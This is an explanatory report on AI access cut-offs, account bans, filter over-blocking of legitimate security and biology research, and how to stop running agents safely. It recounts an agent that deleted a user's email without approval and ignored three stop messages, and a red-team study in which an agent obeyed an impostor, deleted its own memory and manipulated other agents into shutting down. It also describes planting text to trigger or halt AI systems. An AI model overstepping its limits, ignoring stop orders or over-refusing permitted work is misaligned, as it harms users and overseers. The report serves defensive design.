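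Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, numbering more than 100 according to Bove. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July, first on its own services, and promised to restore it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". News reports describe a two-week standoff, but ordinary Fable 5 customers lost access for nearly three weeks, after three days of use. Anthropic apologised for the disruption, but neither of its statements includes an estimate of customers' losses.

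### A control coarser than its target

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

Blocking by location would not have worked either. Suppose a service has 600 American users, 30 of whom live abroad, and 400 users who are foreign nationals, 50 of whom live in the United States.

| Control | Foreign nationals cut off, of 400 | Americans cut off, of 600 |
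|---|---|---|
| Block connections from abroad | 350 | 30 |
| Check every user's nationality | 400, if the checks are accurate | 0, if the checks are accurate |
| Withdraw the model | 400 | 600 |

A block on foreign connections fails to comply with the order because it leaves 50 people with forbidden access, and it also cuts off 30 people whom the order doesn't mention. Only a nationality check or a complete withdrawal complies. Anthropic had no check ready in June, so it had to cut off everyone. In general, a developer that must cut off everyone in a target group but can't identify its members has to cut off the smallest group it can identify that contains them all.

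Some users regained access to Mythos 5 five days before Fable 5 returned. A likely reason is that Mythos 5's users belonged to organisations whose names Anthropic and the government already knew. A list of approved organisations allows finer control than a switch for the whole model, and nobody had a comparable list of Fable 5's users.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality. Such controls would have let Americans keep their access in June. But they would require every user to prove nationality, including people no order has ever targeted, and would make it much easier to exclude only foreigners in future. An order that does so would probably meet less resistance at home than one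 that also disconnects a developer's domestic customers.

### Account bans and appeals

Developers revoke access to individual accounts far more often than governments order a model withdrawn. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describes how the company moderates content using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human review, after which it may warn a user or limit or close their account. A user who thinks the action was a mistake can appeal by email or through the support service.

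The table combines totals that Anthropic published in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which the company updated in July, and in three earlier editions: *System Trust and Reporting* (January 2026), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and *Platform Security* (2025). The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded counts.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as share of appeals | Overturned, as share of bans |
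|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. Reversals could have grown faster than bans because Anthropic's detectors became less accurate as it banned more accounts, because reviewers became more generous, or because the company started banning for a reason that users can more easily disprove, such as their location.

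Neither percentage gives the share of bans that were wrong. The 0.37% would be that share only if every wrongly banned user had appealed and won. The 10.6% covers only users who appealed, and they are unlikely to resemble the rest. A customer who has lost a tool she uses for work has a much stronger reason to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts.

If R is the number of bans overturned, a the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and r the share of those appeals that reviewers grant, then

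wrongful bans = R / (a × r)

provided that every reversal corrects a real mistake. With R = 42,000, suppose that half of the wrongly banned users appeal and reviewers grant half of those appeals. There would then have been 168,000 wrongful bans, or 1.5% of the total. If only one in ten appealed, the number would be 840,000, or 7.4%. Anthropic doesn't publish a or r, and probably can't know a. So 42,000 is best read as a rough minimum, and it is only rough because a reviewer may restore an account out of leniency, and some appeals may concern bans from an earlier period.

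The 11.4 million banned accounts may also belong to far fewer people. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that companies trying to copy a model's abilities by harvesting its answers often use thousands of fake accounts. If a few such operations held most of the banned accounts, the share of banned people who were banned wrongly could be much higher than any of the percentages above.

A ban can also follow the rules and still affect a harmless user. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as grounds for a ban, along with repeated violations of the usage policy. A student in an unsupported country who only asked for help with her homework would lose her appeal, and the ban would count as correct. Banned users on individual plans can still log in and export their data without asking Anthropic. They must also log in with the banned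 account to reach the appeal form, which presumably doesn't help someone who has lost the account to a hijacker.

Anthropic's reversal rate is hard to compare with other companies' rates. Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that online platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' own procedures. That is nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate, but those decisions include removed posts and reduced visibility, which are borderline much more often than account bans are. A low reversal rate can also come from either accurate bans or reviewers who are reluctant to overturn them. OpenAI's figures don't help much either, because its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that they cover only the EU, may count a warning as a suspension, and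 can include several actions for one piece of content.

An outside reviewer who reopened a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, could estimate the error rate directly. Appeals Centre Europe is a roughly similar independent body for social media, but it reviews disputes that users bring rather than random samples. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the services it covers as Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, so a person whose AI account is suspended can't take the case there.

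### When an organisation loses access

Anthropic's counts don't separate firms from individuals, so they don't show how often a whole organisation is cut off. In one documented case, Glasswing programme partners with access to Mythos 5 lost it on 12 June because of an order addressed to Anthropic, not because of their conduct. The US organisations on the government's list waited 14 days to regain access. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over the broader set of partners, domestic and international. A day later it announced that access to both models was restored, but didn't specify whether this included every partner.

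No partner had broken a rule, so none had a ban to appeal. They could regain access only with government approval, which Anthropic had to seek for them. An organisation's nationality still mattered after the controls ended. When Anthropic released the successor, Mythos 5.1, in September, only a set of US organisations could use it at first, while the company again worked with the government on admitting others. A foreign hospital network's security team could therefore have to wait longer than its American counterparts, even if it was entirely trustworthy.

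### Researchers behind the filters

Security and biology researchers more often keep their accounts but can't use the model for particular tasks they need, which is less obvious than losing the model altogether. The problem is the same as in June, except that the restrictions are based on topic instead of nationality.

The most consequential documented case occurred during the July attack on Hugging Face, when its security team wanted to reconstruct what the intruding agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried leading commercial models over their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then ran GLM 5.2, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and finished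 in hours what it says would usually take days.

Fortune (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) both reported the episode, but on this point they rely on Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face doesn't name the providers, so outsiders can't check which safeguard was triggered or whether a differently worded request would have been accepted. The company also makes its money from openly available models, but its conclusion is moderate. It writes that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and that defenders should have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

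The restriction has lasted longer for biologists. Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. On 7 August it announced new filters that, in its own tests, cut biology-related diversions to a weaker model by about 85%. The change mostly helps students, clinicians and patients asking about laboratory results. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5. In September it described the 85% more narrowly, as the reduction in false alarms on basic biology and medical questions.

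In these fields, medical research can involve the same work as a weapons programme. The scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. A biologist diverted from Fable 5 to Opus 5 still gets help, but she is paying for Fable 5 and getting a model that Anthropic chose because it is less capable in her field.

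Security work became easier with Fable 5.1 in September. Anthropic says users of its coding agent can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of that reduction comes from the company now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much better the filters have become at telling attackers from defenders. Requests for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and for code that exploits a vulnerability still go to weaker models.

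### What trusted access changed

Trusted-access programmes check the person or organisation in advance and then relax the filters. OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which vetted defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers. IT Brief New Zealand describes three levels. Everyone can use standard GPT-5.5. Vetted defenders can use the same model with trusted access, which suits work such as malware analysis, code review and checking that a fix works. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, is for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. OpenAI still blocks vetted users from activity such as stealing credentials or breaking into third parties' systems.

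Vetting favours organisations with the staff and paperwork to pass it. In June 2026, OpenAI partly addressed this with a partner programme that lets approved security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small firm could then benefit from the relaxed filters through its security supplier without going through OpenAI's vetting itself. But if the supplier lost its access, its customers would lose theirs too.

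Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved defenders access to certain Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards, and the company plans to add Mythos models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program is meant to give biologists what the August update did not. By September, three months after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and said it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. The programme had not yet changed anything for most biologists.

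Whether these programmes reduce wrongful refusals is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic's September announcement includes no figures for applications, rejections or waiting times, and refusal rates for verified users before and after verification would be more informative than any of these. The Hugging Face case suggests that the programmes are of little use to a team that applies only after discovering an intrusion, if approval takes days. OpenAI's programme already existed in July and permitted malware analysis, so it might have helped if Hugging Face had enrolled beforehand with the right provider.

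### Dependence on one provider

The cost of losing access depends heavily on what the user can switch to. Suppose the firm with the invoice agent loses €1,000 for every day the agent is idle, and its model is unavailable for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was. With no substitute, the firm loses €19,000. If it has a second model that takes one day to connect and does 80% of the work, it loses €1,000 on the first day and €200 on each of the other 18, or €4,600. If the second model takes ten days to connect because nobody has tested it with the firm's software, the firm loses €11,800. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how preparation can matter as much as the quality of the substitute.

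Firms often can't prepare to lose access to a model because they don't know where they depend on it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security tells ITPro that companies should list the models used in their critical processes, the providers behind them, and the data and systems connected to them. A firm may discover from such a list that two products from different vendors rely on the same model, so withdrawing it would stop both.

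The right substitute depends on the kind of cut-off. In June, Anthropic's customers could move to Claude Opus 4.8, often by changing little more than the model name, because the order covered only two models. A customer whose Anthropic account was banned could not have made that switch. They could have used a second provider instead, but some causes affect several providers at once. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, also in June, so customers waiting to switch to that model would have had to wait longer. Providers that worry about the same misuse will probably also block many of the same requests.

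Hugging Face avoided the filters only by abandoning hosted models. It had the hardware and specialists to do that during a live incident, which few hospitals or small software firms have. They also have less bargaining power with a provider and less money to maintain a backup system. Losing a model for three weeks will probably be expensive for a large bank, but a five-person company whose only product runs on that model may have no revenue until it returns.

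## Can the person who needs to stop a running system do so safely?

The person who sees an AI system doing harm may lack the account, permission or time to stop it. Even someone with a working control can do damage by halting the system abruptly or leaving part of its work running.

### Access and time

In one of Perez's scenarios, an AI agent controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while a child is alone in the kitchen. The child has no account with the service and doesn't understand the system, and the oven has no mechanical switch. Her parents may be able to turn the oven off from their phones, but they can't see the smoke.

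It makes sense to let anyone in the room switch off an oven, because an unnecessary stop only delays dinner, while failing to stop it in an emergency could burn the house down. The same switch would be a bad idea on a hospital ventilator, where an unnecessary stop could kill the patient.

People may not press a stop button even when it is within reach. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents aren't enough to prove that the campaign worked, but reminders cost little. Trained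 people hesitate too. Perez cites a 2017 aviation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches they were required to abandon.

Another of his scenarios concerns time. An agent sells an investor's holdings faster than she can read the confirmations. She has the account and the authority to stop it, but most of the damage happens before she can react, and unwinding the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. The number of trades she can't prevent is

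trades completed = trades per minute × minutes until the halt takes effect

Suppose an investor's AI agent makes 30 trades a minute. The investor needs 40 seconds to notice a problem and 20 to log in, and the broker needs another 10 to stop the agent. By then it has made 35 trades. A cap of two trades a minute would have limited it to about two, but would also slow legitimate sales. An investor selling 40 holdings in a falling market would wait 20 minutes instead of 80 seconds. Delaying only suspicious actions would hold up fewer legitimate sales. According to Axios, Anthropic's monitoring can stall a risky action and alert staff, though this helps only when the monitoring detects the risk.

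### An agent that kept going after "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment at Meta, struggled to stop her own AI agent. It ran on a Mac mini using OpenClaw, software for autonomous agents. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway. She told it to stop from her phone at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 pm, but it kept running commands, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

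It is unclear how much email she lost. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete her emails. Her screenshot shows a command to move everything older than 15 February to the trash, except messages on a list to keep, so "entire inbox" is probably an exaggeration. She may also have been able to restore some messages.

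Yue had tested the agent for weeks on a small inbox without trouble. She says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent's program condenses the earlier conversation to fit the model's text limit. Compaction removed the instruction to wait for approval. That explains the first deletions, but not why her three later messages failed to stop the agent. Those messages probably reached only the model and didn't stop the program that carried out its commands. A stop button on her phone that ended the program directly would have spared her the run to her computer, which she was lucky to be near.

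The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covered both weaknesses in interim advice on autonomous agents published on 20 August 2026. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency recommends considering whether an agent could lose important constraints when its program compresses the context, and repeating critical instructions if necessary. It also warns organisations not to rely on instructions alone, but to combine them with technical controls and name the people responsible for each agent. An organisation may want to run its first experiments during office hours, when more staff can watch, and move to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

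In earlier guidance, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC asks organisations to decide before deployment who can stop an agent. Naming someone helps only if that person has a working login and is awake when the agent runs. A firm could test this by asking them to stop a harmless agent at an inconvenient hour and timing how long they take.

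### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez's study also takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in its May 2026 snapshot to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the other 1,400 without access to each other's answers. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

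He fixed the coding rules before the models started. He also fixed and registered a procedure for resolving the models' disagreements before applying it to the full set, although he had already looked at disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents. Under this procedure, he personally decided cases involving agents or physical harm.

Perez counts a stop only if it interrupts the harm while it is happening. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop because the harm had already happened. By this standard, 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80%, had no stop.

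In the other 241 cases, people and institutions usually stopped the system. Companies and other private bodies withdrew it in 76 cases, regulators or other officials intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest match to the popular idea of a kill switch, stopped it in 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system wasn't stopped, somebody could have used an existing stop but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but not available. Perez then coded what was missing as a legal gap if the means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or require their use, and as a technical gap if somebody would first have had to build the means.

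| Group | Cases | Authority missing | Technical capacity missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases without an available stop | 632 | 506 (80%) | 126 (20%) |
| Economic harm | 139 | 128 (92%) | 11 (8%) |
| Societal harm | 143 | 129 (90%) | 14 (10%) |
| Informational harm | 286 | 236 (83%) | 50 (17%) |
| Physical harm | 64 | 13 (20%) | 51 (80%) |
| System that isn't an agent | 538 | 467 (87%) | 71 (13%) |
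| System that assists a human decision | 59 | 34 (58%) | 25 (42%) |
| Agent | 35 | 5 (14%) | 30 (86%) |

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it in court, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. A fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is an example of missing technology, because the car's cameras did not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Perez coded none of the 1,213 incidents as impossible to stop even in principle, but a stop that engineers might have built later could not help the Tesla driver.

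The table provides little evidence about office agents such as Yue's, because only six of the 30 agents without a technical means of stopping them were software agents, while 15 were vehicles and eight were robots. The physical-harm row is also mixed, since 18 of its 51 technical gaps involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or harmful medical advice. Perez did not register this breakdown in advance, so it is better treated as a lead for further research than as a tested result.

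Stops became more common as autonomy increased, from 18% of incidents with systems that aren't agents to 32% with agents. This doesn't contradict the finding that agents often lack a technical stop, because the table leaves out every incident in which somebody stopped the system. Regulators can suspend a driverless taxi's permit, for example, even if nobody could have stopped the car before the crash. Perez doesn't claim to know why stops became more common. The increase also depends on how autonomy was classified, which is one of the less reliable parts of the coding.

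#### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.32 for feasibility, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The models agreed in 60% of cases, so they often classified the same incident differently, and the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 41%. He gives no agreement figure for the finer distinction between missing authority and missing technology because he recorded that distinction only after resolving the disagreements.

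Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five. He had chosen difficult, high-stakes cases, so the error rate across all the incidents is probably lower. His main finding is less sensitive to disagreements between the models. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%, and the pattern also held when he used only incidents on which the models had agreed.

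The finding that missing authority dominates depends on how one classifies deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms. Perez classed these as legal gaps because he thought the main things missing were a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. But he also recognised in his rules that platforms can't reliably screen such content in advance, which could equally make the gap technical. The two kinds of gap would be equally common if 190 of the 506 legal cases were reclassified as technical. Informational harms account for 236 of the legal cases, so classifying them differently could remove the legal majority. The choice would matter much less for vehicles and robots, where the missing element was already mostly technical.

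Perez's 80% could also be much too high if successful stops are reported less often than failures. In an invented example, people stop 500 of 1,000 harmful episodes in time. If 10% of the stopped episodes and 40% of the others reach the database, it will contain 50 stops and 200 failures. The share without a stop would be 80%, as in his study, even though people stopped half of the episodes. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so his figure can't be read as the chance that a harmful AI system will keep running.

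### What a halted agent leaves behind

The invoice firm from earlier also has an agent that pays its suppliers. On a Friday afternoon, the finance manager notices that the agent has started paying invoices the firm has already paid. The batch contains 120 payments of €1,000 each (invented figures). She immediately ends the agent's program.

| Where the payments are | Amount | Effect of ending the agent's program | What else the firm must do |
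|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet started | €25,000 | Prevents them | Nothing |
| With a sub-agent on another server | €15,000 | None | Stop the sub-agent or revoke its credentials |
| In the bank's queue for Monday | €30,000 | None | Hold or cancel them at the bank |
| Completed | €50,000 | None | Ask the suppliers or the bank to return the money |

Her stop worked as designed but protected only €25,000 of €120,000. Perez writes that a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

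In its August advice, the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner explains that this may take more than ending the agent's process. Staff should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its connection to the model. In the example, cutting the sub-agent's connection to the model would stop it from deciding on further payments, while blocking its network access would stop it from sending those it had already decided on. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the model service where possible, which would make it easier to cut one connection without disrupting everything else. None of these measures affects the bank's queue, because the bank has received an ordinary instruction from its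 customer and will carry it out on Monday.

The agent's credentials may also remain valid after it stops. The NCSC's list includes API keys, SSH keys (used to log in to remote machines), authenticated sessions and OAuth grants, which let one program use an account with another service. Ending the program does not revoke any of these, so a sub-agent or an intruder with a copy can continue to use them. Changing a password may not end a session that is already open. The NCSC advises giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime. If a key expires after an hour, forgetting to revoke it exposes the account for at most an hour. A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the bank, can also add the credentials to each request without revealing them to the agent. Shutting down the proxy then blocks every agent that depends on it.

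The order of these steps also matters. If the agent's login is the only one that can cancel queued payments, revoking it leaves the firm unable to cancel them. The finance manager therefore needs separate access to the bank, which she should set up and test before the agent makes its first payment. She can then revoke the agent's login at once and deal with the queued payments herself.

A person stopping a payment system may not want to cancel every queued payment. Some could be genuine, and if the batch includes wages, cancelling it would leave employees unpaid because of somebody else's mistake. Holding the queue allows time to check the payments, as long as somebody does so before they are due. A hold also does much less damage than cancellation if the alarm turns out to be false.

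A halt at the wrong moment can create new errors. Suppose the bank accepts a payment, but the agent's program ends before it updates the firm's ledger. The ledger still lists the invoice as unpaid, so the agent may pay it again after a restart. The firm can prevent this by attaching a unique number to each payment and having the bank reject any number it has already processed. Otherwise, somebody has to compare the ledger with the bank's records before the agent restarts. The NCSC recommends logging the agent's actions and network traffic, and making the logs impossible to alter where practical. This would make the comparison more trustworthy.

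Perez cites a survey of agent security which found that many deployed agents lack any way to reverse their actions. Some actions can't be reversed at all. A firm may recover its money from an honest supplier, but it can't make the recipient of a confidential email forget what they read.

### Safe states

In March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their soonest planned landing, because an aeroplane can be shut down safely only on the ground.

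Shutting down a chemical plant can also be dangerous. A running plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If an operator suddenly cuts the power or closes the wrong valve, the reaction can run away, or the plant can release toxic or flammable gas. Engineers therefore plan the shutdown sequence in advance and build several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms first. If a measurement crosses a set limit, an automatic system of sensors and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection. Many plants are also designed to move towards the safe state if they lose power or a signal.

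IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
- **Category 2** brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The standard doesn't cover payment software, but its categories are a useful guide. A category 0 stop would end the payment agent's program immediately, even halfway through a payment. A category 1 stop would let it finish and record the current payment before revoking its credentials. A category 2 stop would prevent new payments but keep the connection to the bank open, so the manager could see and cancel queued payments.

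For an ordinary fault, a controlled stop (category 1) is probably best, since it avoids a mismatch between the bank and the ledger, though it might allow one more wrong payment. If an intruder controls the agent, that payment could be the one the intruder wants, so an immediate stop is safer. An operator therefore needs at least two kinds of stop and a simple rule for choosing between them. The surrounding program should carry out the controlled stop, because a model that is already malfunctioning shouldn't be relied on to manage its own shutdown. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems can be stopped in a safe state, but according to Perez it doesn't specify what counts as a safe state.

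The safe state can also depend on circumstances that the designers didn't expect. In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis. Pulling over is normally sensible, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but with a person underneath the car, the only safe choice was to stay still. An automatic stop therefore needs a way to check that its usual safe state is safe in the current situation.

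A system also has to stay safe after someone stops it. On 5 July 2013, a freight train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. An AI system can depend on a running component in the same way. If a program has to be running to keep an agent locked out of an account, someone who shuts the program down to contain an incident also removes the lock.

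Stopping one system can also endanger others that depend on it. In 1898, the rules of one London railway required the guard of a train that stopped unexpectedly to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the track. The next train would set them off, and its driver had to stop. If no signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a warning of danger.

Whether an AI agent can be shut down safely depends partly on what other programs do when it stops responding. Suppose an agent checks payments for fraud and another program sends them. If the sending program treats no response as approval, shutting down the agent lets every payment through. If it treats no response as refusal, the result is safer, but legitimate payments are held up until somebody takes over the checks. Neither default works for every system. If an agent releases urgent medical supplies,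 a refusal could do more harm than a missed check, so the hospital would need staff who can approve deliveries by hand.

Another of Perez's scenarios extends this dependence to a whole country. A misaligned agent diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. The plants take days to recover even after someone halts the agent, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. This scenario is hypothetical, but in early September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity. Stored water would protect people in either case, even if nobody could stop the agent quickly.

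Railways also had to decide what should happen when a passenger, who may be the only person to see a fire, pulls the alarm. On current British trains, the alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. This can fail if nobody tells passengers that the alarm has worked. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, smoke filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, so about 13, including children, climbed out from the ends of the carriages onto the track. At Clapham Common station in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off a train that had stopped only partly alongside the platform.

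The alarm had worked both times, but the passengers couldn't tell. Someone who presses stop on an AI agent can be just as uncertain if the screen doesn't change. She may pull out a cable in the middle of a controlled shutdown, or assume that everything has stopped and walk away while a sub-agent keeps making payments. A stop control should therefore confirm that it has received the order, show what has stopped and list what is still running. Yue had a chat window on her phone, but she couldn't be sure the agent had stopped until she reached the computer.

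## Can outsiders misuse a shutdown mechanism?

A stop control that anyone can reach is quick to use in an emergency, but also easy to abuse. Washington's transit authority initially didn't publicise the stop buttons on its escalators because it was worried about pranksters. According to Perez, officials feared that a needless stop could make riders fall. After an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider, the authority ordered prominent signs in 1989. Hiding a button is a poor way to protect it, because rescuers don't have the time to look for it that pranksters do.

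A lock is better protection. A control that requires a password or a key keeps pranksters out wherever it is, but it also delays the rescuer. Authentication is worth the delay when

wrongful stops prevented × cost of each > emergencies × minutes of delay × harm per minute

Suppose an AI agent that pays a firm's suppliers has one emergency a year, during which it wastes €1,000 a minute. If staff need three minutes to log in and stop it, the login requirement costs the firm €3,000 a year. If the requirement also prevents 12 needless stops a year at €500 each, it saves €6,000 and is worth having. But if the only person with a login is asleep and takes two hours to respond, the delay costs €120,000. Giving several people a quick login would avoid that risk and preserve most of the protection.

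The number of wrongful stops also depends on what people can gain from them. Few people profit from stopping an escalator, but a thief could profit from stopping an agent that checks payments for fraud. A firm that has never had a malicious stop could still have one.

Any passenger on a British train can use the alarm, but between stations it only alerts the driver. The train operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious alarm activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Misuse also carries a fine, but the fine deters only people who expect to be identified, and Perez notes that it may be impossible to trace who pressed a button that everyone can reach.

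### Stop orders from impostors

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty AI researchers interacted with a group of agents and tried to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software Yue used, and took instructions through the chat service Discord.

One agent, Ash, had refused requests from a researcher who wasn't its owner. The researcher then changed their display name to match the owner's. In the same channel, Ash detected that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed and refused again. In a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the impostor as its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and let the impostor rename it and take over its administration.

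It is less clear whether Ash shut down. The paper's summary of the case says Ash complied with a shutdown order, and Perez repeats this, but a screenshot caption says only that it began preparing to shut down. Either way, the legitimate owner would have lost a working agent, because the deleted files contained its instructions and everything it had recorded.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. This would help on Discord, though other services may not offer a reliable ID. Having the harness check the sender before it carries out a stop order would be safer still, since an impostor can't use persuasion to get past a check in conventional software. When stop orders are sent as chat messages, an agent may ignore its owner, as Yue's did three times, or obey a stranger, as Ash did. A button that requires the owner's login and ends the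 program directly would have prevented both failures.

An outsider may not need to impersonate anyone to interrupt a service that other people are using. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them justifiably complained. He rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the server, after which it refused to help other users. Ash had been promising to leave for over an hour when its owner told it to stay, and it immediately agreed.

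A stop order can also come from another agent. In a third case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules that the researcher could later change. Ash then tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it removed several people from the server. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) warns that attackers can pose as trusted agents if authentication is weak. Stronger authentication would not have helped here, because the orders came from Ash itself. The other agents needed a way to check whether Ash was allowed to shut them down.

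These cases show that such failures are possible, but they don't show how common they are. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and they also report that the agents rejected some attempts to manipulate them.

### False alarms provoked on purpose

An outsider can set off an automatic shutdown by making legitimate activity look harmful. Russian state hackers did this to AI tools that might have analysed their malware, by planting alarming text in it. An intruder could also get a whole firm suspended by using its account to break the developer's rules.

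Published false-alarm rates don't measure this risk, because they mostly come from users who weren't trying to set off the detector. A rate of 0.1% is little reassurance to a firm if a saboteur can choose whom to target and when.

Provoked alarms also make real ones less credible. In the hypothetical service with a million daily sessions, about 9% of the halts were correct. If a saboteur provokes 10,000 more false alarms a day, that share falls to 0.9%. Staff could not review so many alarms carefully, and the operator might raise the threshold or turn the trigger off. A saboteur could then misuse the service with less risk of being stopped. An operator can reduce the incentive to provoke false alarms by having the trigger block a single action rather than an entire account, so that each false alarm does less damage.

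### Text that halts an agent

A website under attack from somebody else's agent has no access to the agent's model, credentials or server. It does control the text on its own pages, which the agent has to read. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, built a benchmark called KILLBENCH to measure whether such text can halt an agent. Each trial has three steps:

1. The researchers give an agent one of 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal data from a website.
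2. They add a text intended to halt the agent to the second page it opens.
3. They record whether the agent refuses before reaching the text, stops as soon as it reads it, stops later or never stops.

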